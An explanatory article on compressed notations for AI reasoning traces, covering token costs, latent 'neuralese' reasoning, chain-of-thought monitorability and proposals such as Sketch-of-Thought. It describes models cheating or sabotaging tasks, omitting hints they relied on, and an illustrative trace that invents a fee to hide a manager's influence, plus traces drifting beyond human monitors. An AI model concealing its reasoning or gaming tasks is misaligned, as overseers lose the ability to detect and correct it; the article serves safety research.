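# Compressed notations for AI reasoning that humans can still read

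## What a reasoning trace does and why developers want it shorter

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its answer. Most traces are in ordinary language, so people and monitors can read them. Monitors are usually other models that scan the text for errors and misbehaviour. But English is long, and generating each word takes time and money, so developers have looked for shorter forms. The most compact form replaces text with vectors, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, which carry the reasoning from step to step. Researchers call this latent reasoning or, informally, neuralese. A dense notation is a proposed compromise, a written form of reasoning that takes fewer tokens than English prose and that people can still follow.

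The potential savings and risks of a compressed notation depend on what the trace does for the model.

### Tokens and forward passes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often around 100,000. To produce one token, the model runs its network once over the user's question and everything the model has written so far. This run, called a forward pass, goes through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass.

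A model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can take a calculation only so far. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the trace to a scratchpad, where the model writes down the intermediate result from the first part of a problem and then uses it as input for the next part.

A small example, invented for illustration, will serve for comparing notations. A shop sells 20 pens and then 10 more, at 3 dollars each. How much money does it take in? In full English the trace might run:

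> The shop sold 20 pens first, and then it sold 10 more pens. To find the total number of pens sold, I add 20 and 10, which gives 30 pens. Each pen costs 3 dollars, so to find the total revenue I multiply 30 by 3. That gives 90 dollars. The answer is 90 dollars.

That trace is 55 words, or roughly 65 tokens including punctuation. A current model could answer without writing any of it, but the problem is small enough to show what each word does.

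### Storing results and buying computation

The more obvious use of the trace is storage. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result computed in a late layer cannot return to an early layer within the same pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model can only send it back by writing a token. For example, a higher layer might add 20 and 10. Once the model writes "30", later passes can read it at the bottom layer and use every layer for the multiplication. The paper calls this working memory and concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the trace at some point.

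Complexity theory supports them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without a trace, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems. With T steps of written reasoning, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. By this standard, a notation that cuts every trace to a third of its length would be safe, since a third of a linear length is still linear. But these theorems describe growth and don't determine how many tokens a particular problem needs.

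*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much serial work actual models can do between one token and the next. It breaks a network down into elementary operations and counts those on the longest path that does not go through a readable intermediate step. Each written token is such a step, so the count restarts from zero there. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds run from 4,490 operations for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Text length has little effect on these bounds. The formula for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight operations.

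Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply a closely related measure to open-weight models. The measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years, so long serial work still has to go through the trace. It ignores ordinary post-training by design, including heavy penalties on length. So by this measure, teaching a model to write tersely in its usual tokens does not increase the serial work it can do silently between two tokens, though it does reduce the number of passes.

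That reduction also affects the trace's other function, which is to give the model an additional forward pass with each token, regardless of the token's content. The clearest evidence for this function comes from meaningless tokens.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer model to decide whether any three tuples in a list of number tuples add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots between question and answer, but its accuracy stayed low when it had to answer immediately. Learning to use the dots was difficult. Training had to include worked solutions that split the puzzle into independent sums, and solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones did not work. In theory, dots let a model compute many sums in parallel but do not give it more sequential steps, so they don't enable it to solve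 inherently serial problems.

Large models now show the effect without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted dots, counting sequences or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised the accuracy of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On a task that adds two remembered facts, DeepSeek gained only three points. Filler placed before the question had no effect, and the gains level off and then reverse as the filler gets very long. Brauer and colleagues also found the equations' intermediate values in the network's internal states at the dots, laid out much as in a single ordinary pass but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down.

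So a shorter trace can lose accuracy even when it loses no information. Removing "To find the total number of pens sold," from the pen trace takes away nothing a reader needs, but the model then runs about nine fewer times. That loss is harmless on this sum but may not be on a hard problem. The filler experiments don't measure how large it would be, because they added empty tokens to a prompt that had no trace rather than removing connective words from a complete one. Together with the theory, they suggest that keeping intermediate results like the "30" matters more than keeping such phrases. Removing a phrase loses some parallel computation, while removing the "30" breaks the serial chain unless the model can do both steps in one pass.

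### What length costs

A model generates tokens one at a time, so a longer trace takes longer to produce. *OneLatent* (2026), which describes a system that compresses a trace into a single vector, states that generation cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens. Memory use rises too, because the model stores values for every earlier token to use in generating later ones. As an illustration, at 10 dollars per million tokens and 50 tokens per second, a trace of 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents and takes nearly seven minutes. With a compression ratio of 3 (three tokens of the ordinary trace for each token of the short one), the same trace would cost about 7 cents and take a little over two minutes. An agent that reasons afresh before each of several hundred actions would save that money and time on every action.

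Reasoning traces do seem to be longer than necessary. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that each problem has a "token complexity" for a given model, a minimum number of tokens below which the model fails. On mathematics benchmarks, asking models to be concise shortened their traces by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 at similar accuracy. The estimated optimum was 3.2 to 11.2 times shorter than the default. That optimum assumes the model uses exactly the minimum number of tokens for each problem, which would require knowing that number beforehand, so it is better read as a limit than a target. The minimum also varies by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet needed an average of 17.9 tokens, while the smaller Claude Haiku needed 42.4 at similar accuracy.

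### What a reader gets from a trace

Despite these drawbacks, reasoning traces have a benefit that nobody designed, which is that they can reveal misbehaviour. When models cheat on a task or follow instructions planted in a web page, they often write in the trace that they are doing so. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples. They also list less dramatic uses, such as detecting when a model has recognised a test as a test, or when a low score came from a bug in the testing software. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the trace can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

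People run together three properties of a trace here, and a change of notation can affect each of them separately.

Legibility is how well a reader can follow what the trace says, whether or not it is true. Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests of faithfulness that cut traces short, planted mistakes in them or reworded them to see whether the answer changed. Other tests plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it. Brauer and colleagues, summarizing that work, note that reasoning models often leave out hints they relied on, with disclosure below 20% in some settings and much higher in others.

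Monitorability is narrower and more practical. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of the agent's actions, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. It depends on the monitor as much as on the trace. In the paper's example, a monitor that knows no French can't use a faithful trace written in French.

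The pen shop example shows how the three can differ. Suppose the prompt also contains a note that the manager expects the answer to be 100, and the model answers 100 because of the note. The developer wants a monitor to detect that influence.

| What the trace contains | Legible to an English reader | Faithful | Monitorable for the note's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy English arithmetic that reaches 100 through an invented packaging fee | Yes | No | No |
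| A full account in French of taking over the manager's figure | No | Yes | Only by a monitor that reads French |
| "Manager expects 100, go with that," then muddled arithmetic | Mostly | In part | Yes |

The last row is why many safety researchers have stopped asking for complete faithfulness. No trace records everything that happened in the network. The standard in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) is only whether a monitor can tell that something was among the key factors behind the answer. The paper warns, as its title suggests, that a model may need its trace to reach the answer and still leave out what the monitor is looking for. Using the trace as working memory guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in it.

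The middle row matters most for a dense notation, because a monitor that has learned the symbols may follow a trace that a newcomer cannot. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the legibility of traces by asking a language model to grade them, but leaves open how well AI monitors might understand text that is unintelligible to people. A notation could pass every automated check even though people can no longer follow it. Guan and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the loss of performance or extra expense a developer accepts to keep traces monitorable. In their tests, longer traces are generally easier to monitor, so part of the tax comes from producing longer traces.

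### How much a token can carry

The case for giving up text altogether usually rests on comparing how many bits a token and a vector can hold. A token chosen from 100,000 equally likely options carries log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, and a trace of N tokens carries at most N times as much. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each nominally holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as one token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison using about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a vector, a gap of some 2,700 times.

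The nominal figure counts every bit pattern the vector could contain, but the network can produce reliably and tell apart only a fraction of them. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) therefore writes the capacity of a single vector as d_eff·log₂B, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that carry independent information and B is the number of values the network can distinguish in each. For example, 256 coordinates with 16 distinguishable values each, which are invented but not unreasonable numbers, give 256 × 4 = 1,024 bits, a sixty-fourth of the nominal capacity.

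Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a single vector can hold. They froze a language model and repeatedly adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a given text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, this worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens. The model can guess much of any English text unaided, so the vector supplied only part of the information. It reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,866 bits, or 7% of the vector's nominal capacity of 65,536 bits. Each text also needed a separate optimisation, which no model does while it reasons.

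Even those bits are of doubtful use. Kuratov and colleagues accepted 99% accuracy, measured with the correct preceding tokens supplied at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) instead let the model continue from its own output. Average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell to about 40%, because the remaining errors were mostly in the first two tokens and disrupted everything after them. Growing the text one token at a time and requiring perfect reproduction fixed this, at an average of 1,438 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues then put such a vector in front of benchmark questions. Scores on multiple-choice questions dropped, even with the original text still in view, and performance collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write out an answer. They attribute this to the vector steering the model into reciting the text without encoding its content in a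 form the model can use.

These experiments fitted vectors to existing text. A model trained to reason in vectors might use them better, but it might also fill them with noise. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* that latent states can hold spurious correlations along with the reasoning. A vector can still hold far more information than a token, since 4,866 bits is nearly 300 times a token's maximum. However, the figure of 4,000 doesn't predict how much better such a model would reason.

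The token's 16.6 bits are also nominal, and English text carries far less. If 4,866 bits were enough to pin down 1,568 tokens of book prose, each token carried on average roughly 3 bits that the model could not have guessed. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) shows that most tokens in reasoning traces are also highly predictable. These are often word endings or pieces of a formula. The uncertainty is concentrated in a minority of tokens where the reasoning could have gone another way.

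Any savings from a dense notation with the same vocabulary have to come from that gap, because the notation cannot carry more than 16.6 bits per token. Adding new symbols barely raises this limit, because doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit per token, and doubling the bits would take a vocabulary of ten billion. The remaining options are to remove redundancy or drop content. Removing all redundancy from text as predictable as that book prose would cut it to about a fifth of its length, but the result would be useless to a reader, because every token would be equally unexpected and a single misreading could spoil the rest. People rely on redundancy to follow a text and notice its mistakes, so a notation for human readers has to stop well short of removing it all.

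Beyond that, a shorter trace means less content. In the pen trace, the numbers 20, 10 and 3 repeat the question, and the only new results are 30 and 90. A trace of just those two numbers would still store the results the model needs. A reader could work out here that 30 is the number of pens and 90 is the number of dollars, but would get lost twenty thousand tokens into a hard problem with hundreds of unlabeled numbers.

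## Proposals for a language between English and vectors

Nicholas Andresen's essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* (January 2026) gives the clearest account of the problem that a dense notation would solve. Andresen thinks English handicaps a model because its redundancy and ambiguity waste tokens. A developer who insists on readable traces accepts this loss of efficiency, called the monitorability tax. Andresen thought the tax was small when he wrote, since the leading models all reasoned in text and no major lab had released a competitive model that reasons in vectors. He expected it to grow sharply if someone found an efficient way to train such a model. A lab that kept its traces readable while its competitors didn't would then sell a worse product for the sake of a property that most customers can't see and don't know to ask for.

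Andresen proposes measuring monitorability so that developers can agree on norms, which can then become standards and eventually law. In a comment below his essay, a reader wonders whether the formality of human language makes it an unnatural scratchpad for a model, and suggests that a new structured language, "more compressed than English, more readable than Neuralese", could stop the tax from growing too large.

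The commenter doesn't say what the symbols would be, how a model would learn them, how much shorter the traces should get or who should be able to read them. "Structured" rules out very little, since Python, court stenography and a list of database records are all structured. Almost any written text would also meet the requirement of being more readable than vectors, even text that no person could follow in practice.

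### What the related proposals would change

Wang and Wen (2025), in *Building a Unified AI-Centric Language System*, offer a more detailed design that would replace natural language inside the model altogether. They draw on Esperanto, which has almost no irregular forms, and Lojban, a constructed language with a grammar based on predicate logic and designed to give every sentence exactly one reading. They list six principles for the new language: one parse per sentence, no grammatical exceptions, brevity, a vocabulary that can grow without limit, little reliance on context, and fast parsing with explicit markers for the role of each word. A developer would translate all the training data into this language and train the model on nothing else. Software would then translate users' questions into the language and the model's answers back into natural language.

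Some of these principles conflict. Pronouns save tokens because the reader fills in the meaning from context, so a language that avoids them needs more tokens to be clear. Wang and Wen also expect that a model trained on a regular language could be smaller. They cite a translation model that lost almost no quality when researchers removed 38 of its 48 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. That result shows only that the model had more heads than it needed, not whether a more regular language would reduce the number needed. Wang and Wen ran no experiment, but they propose training two models of equal size, one on English and one on a small toy language, to compare their accuracy, speed and memory use.

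A forum post, *Artificial Languages for Efficient Training of Large Language Models*, describes much the same pipeline and compares it to a compiler, which turns source code into a simplified internal form before producing machine code. The post predicts that the simpler language would allow a narrower network with the same number of layers, but acknowledges that reliable translation in both directions would be hard to build. This proposal is also untested. In both designs, people would normally see only the translation. A monitor would have to read either the internal language, which isn't designed for human readers, or a translation that could contain mistakes.

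*Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* proposes changing the architecture and leaving the language alone. Models now reduce the vector at the end of each pass to one token, which the next pass reads. The post suggests turning each vector into several tokens, or perhaps a whole sentence, and then condensing that text into the next input. Written text would remain the only route from the last layer back to the first. One commenter doubts that people could read the result, because nobody has written in parallel groups of tokens for a model to imitate. The author replies that a small decoder would write ordinary text in the ordinary order. The post includes no test of this. Even if it worked, the trace would be at least as long for a person to read, because the method only reduces the number of passes through the large network.

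Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, moves furthest from text by proposing "quasilinguistic neural representations", which are graphs with a vector at each node. The links serve as grammar and the vectors as words. Drexler argues that this language would be at least as expressive as English, because vectors can represent any word, graphs can represent any sentence structure, and both can represent other things too. In the pen shop example, the node for the total number of pens would link to the nodes for the two sales and to the node for revenue. A reader could follow those links to see that the total depends on both sales, but would still need a way to translate the vector at each node into words. Drexler expects his representations to be easier to interpret than the models of 2021, but his paper is a prospectus and reports no experiments.

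*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes the most modest proposal and the only one with results. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and models have different concepts, so that a model's idea of good code only partly matches a programmer's. They propose new words for concepts that one side has and the other lacks. To create a word, they add one entry to the model's vocabulary and train only that entry's vector. In their proof of concept, one new word controlled the length of the model's responses and another made the responses more varied.

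They answer the objection that existing words can describe any concept by arguing that a long description is clumsy and can't combine with other words. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house, but would have trouble arriving at "houseboat". New words would also save tokens in a reasoning trace. If a concept takes ten tokens to spell out and comes up fifty times, replacing the description with a single token saves 450.

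The same group then tested whether people can find out what such a word means, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They trained words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, and asked the model to explain each one in English. They then put each explanation into a prompt to check whether it produced the same behaviour as the new word. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but affect the model in a similar way. This is a problem for any notation built from familiar words, because a reader may recognise every word and still misjudge its effect on the model. Neither experiment tested the new words as a medium for reasoning, only as a way to steer answers.

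| Proposal | What would change | What a person would read | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on Andresen's essay | The language of the trace | A structured notation, not specified | No |
| Wang and Wen | The language of all training data | A translation | No |
| *Artificial Languages for Efficient Training of Large Language Models* | The language of all training data | A translation | No |
| *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* | The number of tokens passed on at each step | Ordinary text | No |
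| Drexler | Words become vectors, grammar becomes a graph | The links, and vectors that need interpreting | No |
| Hewitt and colleagues | A few new words in the vocabulary | English with new words | Yes, for steering answers |

### The argument behind the compromise

None of these authors sets out the full case for a dense notation, which is roughly that text is an inefficient medium for reasoning and competition pushes developers toward more efficient ones. On this argument, a more efficient notation that people can still read would lower the monitorability tax, so developers would keep their traces readable for longer.

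The first premise is true if "wasteful" means that text uses more tokens than its content needs. Models can compress documents heavily when they write for other models. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing documents to 27.9% of their original length with 99.5% semantic fidelity, measured mainly by whether a model could still answer questions about them. Unlike a finished document, a reasoning trace is written while the model is still computing, so some tokens that look redundant may be useful to it.

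"Wasteful" can also mean that text holds the model back because each token carries so little information. The evidence for that is weaker. In the discussion below *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese*, one commenter reports simple tests in which reasoning traces were more predictable than other model output. The commenter adds that reinforcement learning should easily find ways to pack more into each token, and apparently hasn't. If models don't use the capacity they already have, a notation could compress their traces a lot. But models would then also gain less from the extra capacity of vectors, which would make a compromise less necessary. The tests give only an upper bound on the information in a trace, and another commenter says models might still do best with traces that are both long and dense.

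Competition clearly favours shorter traces, because developers pay for every token and users wait for it. As Andresen points out, training therefore reinforces shorter paths to the same answer. It is less clear that competition favours unreadable traces. OpenAI's o3 drifted into odd, compressed English, but Andresen found the traces of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 progressively more legible and suspects that OpenAI corrected the problem deliberately. If he is right, OpenAI has put some effort into keeping its traces readable despite heavy competition.

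Models that reason in vectors had also been hard to train efficiently. When a model learns from existing text, every input is known beforehand, so the hardware can process a whole passage at once. A model that reasons in vectors must finish each step before starting the next, which leaves most of the hardware idle. The competitive threat from vectors therefore depends on a technical advance in training.

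Andresen also cites Guan and colleagues, who found that the monitorability tax is "surprisingly small". They compared a larger model with a smaller one that thinks for longer, both reasoning in text. The comparison shows that developers can gain some monitorability today with little sacrifice, but it doesn't measure what they would lose by refusing to use vectors.

The third premise, that a dense notation would lower the tax, depends on whether vectors turn out to be cheaper than English or more capable. Take the earlier trace of 20,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents in English and about 7 cents at a compression ratio of 3. If a model could do the same reasoning in vectors for 2 cents, the developer would pay 18 cents extra for English but only about 5 cents extra for the notation. If instead vectors cost the same as English but solve problems that text-based models can't, a cheaper notation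 would do nothing to close that gap. And since longer traces are generally easier to monitor, shortening them may also reduce the monitorability that the developer is paying for.

Getting a model to use the notation may also be difficult. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on puzzle solution traces generated by hand-written programs. Some of these traces began with words like "Bit" or "Group", whereas the model's own traces usually begin with "I". Given the correct text so far, the trained model predicted the next token of these traces with a fidelity of 0.92 to 0.95. When it wrote on its own, always choosing the most probable token, it never began a trace in the new style.

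The trained model also didn't stay brief. Its training traces were at most 274 tokens long, but on most types of puzzle it typically wrote between 1,000 and 3,800. A version trained on a compressed dialect for one type of puzzle scored 0.72 on the competition's hidden test, down from 0.82, and Patel attributes the drop to the model's failure to adopt the new style. These results show that a model can learn a notation and still not reason in it, though this was one small model with a light form of fine-tuning, and heavier training may well do better.

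Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires the notation to stay readable after developers adopt it. Andresen compares traces with natural languages, which also get shorter and stranger over time. Human languages change slowly because listeners have to understand speakers, whereas a model can be rewarded for its answer even if nobody understands its trace. The same would be true of a dense notation. A developer could use a parser to reject lines that break the grammar, but a parser can't detect when a permitted symbol has acquired a new meaning. Someone would have to keep checking how the model uses the symbols, and that work should count as part of the tax too.

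### When short text takes more tokens

A notation full of special symbols can be less compact than it looks, because a model's computation depends on the number of tokens and a rare symbol can take several. Computers store text as bytes, and in UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte while most mathematical symbols take three. A common type of tokenizer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together in a large body of text. Frequent words become single tokens, but the bytes of a rare character may never merge. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports an extreme case. In short words in Ol Chiki and Tifinagh, two scripts that are scarce in training data, every character took three tokens even with a vocabulary of 64,000.

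Logical symbols have the same problem to a lesser degree. Patel measured these costs for a tokenizer with about 131,000 entries:

| Symbol | Tokens | Plain spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊕ | 3 | XOR | 2 |
| ≠ | 2 | != | 1 |
| ∧ or ∨ | 2 | AND or OR | 1 |
| ¬ | 2 | NOT | 1 |
| → | 1 | -> | 1 |

The formula ¬A ∧ (B ⊕ C) is true when A is false and exactly one of B and C is true. If we count each letter as one token and leave out the brackets, it takes 10 tokens (2 for ¬, 2 for ∧, 3 for ⊕ and 3 for the letters). "NOT A AND (B XOR C)" takes 7 (1 for NOT, 1 for AND, 2 for XOR and 3 for the letters). The symbolic version takes 43% more tokens, even though it has half as many characters, not counting brackets and spaces.

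Programming languages show a similar pattern. APL is famous for its brevity and has a special glyph for each operation. In *which programming languages are most token efficient*, Martin Alderson compared solutions to the same programming tasks using a version of the GPT-4 tokenizer. APL averaged 110 tokens, while J, a related language that uses only ordinary keyboard characters, averaged 70. Alderson warns that this was "not a scientific study", and the tasks were few.

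Chinese text is also short on the page, but it can take more tokens than English. In the test behind *Japanese is the most expensive language in terms of input tokens*, the same article had 2,053 characters in English and 707 in Chinese. At the measured rates of 4.75 and 1.33 characters per token, that is about 432 tokens for English and 532 for Chinese.

One proposal is to change the tokenizer. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* initially represents many rare characters with two bytes instead of three. Together with some learned merges, this cut a 24-character fragment of Ol Chiki from 63 tokens to 39. A tokenizer trained on symbolic text can also keep whole commands together. In *Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding* (2026), \frac, the command that typesets a fraction, becomes one token, while a rival method splits it into two. *Token Sugar* (2025) adds a new token for each common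 pattern in program code. The model writes that token followed by the parts that vary, and software expands the result into the original code.

The extra tokens come from the tokenizer, so a developer who trains a model from scratch can avoid them. This is harder with an existing model, because it has to learn a vector for each new token, and Wang and Wen concede that models may learn rare tokens less well.

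The other reply is that a dense notation doesn't need special symbols. The pen trace took about 65 tokens in English. Written as "20+10=30; 30*3=90", it takes 11 tokens if the tokenizer treats each number as one token, or 16 if it splits numbers into digits. The labels "pens:" and "$:" add about four more and show what 30 and 90 refer to. The compression ratio is still between 3 and 4, all from leaving out sentences. Patel ended up writing every trace in plain keyboard characters, with operators spelled out as words. With today's tokenizers, a notation that uses few tokens would look more like abbreviated English than formal logic.

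### What algebra and Lojban suggest

Algebra is the obvious precedent for a dense notation that people can read. It is far shorter than prose, millions of people have learned it, and it makes some reasoning easier. Notations meant for every subject have a much worse record, which the essayist Gwern reviews in *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*. Leibniz hoped for a logical language in which philosophers could settle disputes by calculation. In the seventeenth century John Wilkins sorted the universe into forty categories and built words from them, so that "de" meant an element, "deb" fire and "deba" a flame. Later attempts include E-Prime, a form of English without the verb "to be", and Lojban. Gwern finds no sign that any of them made people noticeably more rational or intelligent.

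He attributes a notation's power to specialisation. It gives short forms to the operations that are common in one field and makes everything else longer. People have to know the field well to choose the right short forms, so good notations usually develop alongside discoveries. Physicists first wrote Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism as 20 equations and only later reduced it to the familiar four. Wilkins had to fix his categories in advance, and they included a class of stones divided into common, moderate, precious, transparent and insoluble. Anyone who designs a complete vocabulary for machine reasoning today would face the same difficulty.

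Kenneth Iverson, who created APL, was more optimistic about general notations. In his Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (1979), he complained that mathematical notation isn't universal, because a symbol's meaning can vary by subject or author. He thought a single language could combine the strengths of mathematics with those of programming languages, which are general, unambiguous and executable. In his view, a good notation makes it easy to express whatever comes up in a problem, suggests related results, hides detail, uses a small vocabulary and lends itself to proofs. In APL, +/⍳5 adds the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The same two pieces, +/ and ⍳5, appear in +/+\⍳5, which adds up the running totals and gives 35, the number of atoms in a pyramid-shaped crystal with five layers.

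An executable trace would be valuable because a monitor could run each line and check the result. But Iverson's examples all come from mathematics and computing, so they don't show that such a notation could express everything a model reasons about. Monitors often need the part it would leave out. In the earlier example, the prompt included a note that the manager expected the answer to be 100. APL can express the arithmetic briefly, but it has no short way to write "manager expects 100, go with that". A model reasoning only in APL could still follow the note but would have no natural way to mention it.

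The historical record is weaker evidence against a dense notation than it first seems, because Leibniz and the General Semantics movement had the harder goal of improving human thought. A notation for reasoning traces only has to save tokens without losing accuracy, and English is redundant enough to allow that in most subjects. The notation also doesn't have to be universal. Mathematicians write formulas where formulas help and put ordinary sentences between them, and Gwern sees this as the normal role of a general language, which connects the specialised ones and borrows useful words from them. Hewitt and colleagues' new words would fit easily into such a mixture. The best-supported compromise is therefore terse English that switches to an existing notation wherever there is one, but keeps statements about goals, instructions and doubts in words. It would save fewer tokens than a language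 designed from scratch, but people already know most of it.

### Who has to be able to read it

The proposals call for a readable notation but don't specify who should be able to read it. A notation for the general public would have to stay close to English, which limits how much it can compress the reasoning. Andresen also describes a drawback of showing reasoning to the public. If users see summaries of the reasoning and rate the responses, developers who train on those ratings end up rewarding reasoning that looks reassuring.

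Trained experts could read a much denser notation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite an experiment in which researchers extracted new strategies from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. But learning takes effort, and Iverson warned that a notation becomes less useful the more vocabulary and rules its users must remember. Experts also can't read very much. A trace of 20,000 English tokens is roughly 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Shortening it to a third of its length would save time only if experts could read the shorter version at more than a third of that speed.

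Other models will therefore do most of the reading, and they can follow text that people can't. Zhu and colleagues told models to compress documents for a non-human reader, mixing languages and replacing phrases with emoji and logical symbols. They call the result BabelTele. On questions about ten long passages, university students did worse with BabelTele than with the original text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. BabelTele is also far from ordinary writing. Across eight other language models, its perplexity, a standard measure of how hard text is to predict, was 14 to 22 times that of the originals.

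Models also differ in how well they read this kind of text. In a test with 214 questions, a DeepSeek model answered 94.4% correctly from the original passages, 90.2% from versions compressed by GPT-5.4, 78.5% from versions it had compressed itself, and 69.6% from versions compressed by a Kimi model. Since DeepSeek could read GPT-5.4's compressed text well, its lower score on its own versions was probably mostly due to how it wrote them. Stronger compression also tended to make the reading model reason for longer before it answered, so a very terse trace may shift some of the computation to the monitor.

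Human readability matters most for checking the model that monitors the traces, and this takes much less reading than checking every trace. If only another model had to be able to read the trace, BabelTele would qualify, but people would have to rely on the monitor's account of the trace. They couldn't tell a false alarm from a real one or notice what the monitor had missed. A trained person would need to be able to work slowly through a flagged passage and decide whether the monitor was right. The notation could therefore be too dense for the public, provided that its symbols have stable meanings that a person can learn.

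## Sketch-of-Thought: asking a model to write in shorthand

A developer can get terse, partly symbolic traces from an existing model by asking for them. *Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) does this with written instructions and a few worked examples, without changing the model's weights. The traces are close to clipped English mixed with existing notation. The paper also measures the effect on length and accuracy.

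### Three kinds of shorthand

Sketch-of-Thought has three styles. Conceptual chaining links key terms with arrows, chunked symbolism turns a problem into equations, and expert lexicons uses the abbreviations and symbols of a technical field. The paper gives these examples:

| Style | Question | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual chaining | Which currency do people use in Seoul? | #Seoul → #South Korea → Won |
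| Chunked symbolism | Julie buys 4 packs of 12 markers and gives 10 markers away. How many are left? | total = 4 * 12 = 48<br>leftover = 48 - 10 = 38 |
| Expert lexicons | Is a STEMI patient who is allergic to aspirin at risk from MONA therapy? | STEMI → ST-Elevation MI, MONA → Morphine, O2, Nitrates, Aspirin, so Aspirin ∈ MONA |

A small classifier, the router, picks a style for each question. Aytes and colleagues built it from DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters, and trained it on 14,200 questions that GPT-4o had sorted into the three styles. Its input contains only the question and a placeholder for any long document or image that comes with it. On 2,250 test questions, its choice matched GPT-4o's 96.4% of the time.

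The software then sends the main model the prompt for that style. The prompt explains the style, lists the steps for applying it, sets rules and ends with a reminder about format. The rules for conceptual chaining, for instance, require arrows and forbid full sentences. Three worked examples follow the prompt, and the model then writes its trace and answer.

For chunked symbolism, the rules tell the model to define its variables, write explicit equations, label units and put one calculation on each line. Applied strictly to the pen shop, they give:

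```
n1 = 20 pens
n2 = 10 pens
p = 3 $/pen
n = 20 + 10 = 30 pens
r = 30 × 3 = $90
```

This takes about 35 tokens, compared with about 65 in English. The first three lines only repeat the question, even though another rule tells the model not to restate the problem. If the trace were written more loosely, like the marker example, it would be much the same as the short labelled sums given earlier. It would also be easier to read, because its variables would have words for names. The paper's examples vary in how they name variables. One about a discount uses op, d, dp and fp without explanation, so the reader has to work out that op is the original price and fp the final one.

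When Aytes and colleagues relied on examples alone, models often left out the tags that mark where the trace begins and ends. Adding explicit formatting rules nearly eliminated the problem. They also tried a single prompt that described all three styles and let the model choose, but models with fewer than 70 billion parameters made many formatting errors or went back to wordy reasoning. This is one reason for using a separate router to choose the style.

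### Savings and losses

Aytes and colleagues tested seven models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, two Llama models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main experiment used 15 English datasets, with 150 questions from each and three attempts per question. Further tests in other languages and with images bring the total to 18 datasets. The baselines were ordinary English reasoning, a prompt that limits the whole trace to 45 words, and Chain of Draft, which limits each step to five words.

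On average, Sketch-of-Thought shortened traces by 75%, from 233 tokens to 59, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.3%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 84%" comes from a smaller test in other languages. German traces shrank from 306 tokens to 48, and Korean traces from 308 to 49. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in German and 0.8 points in Korean.

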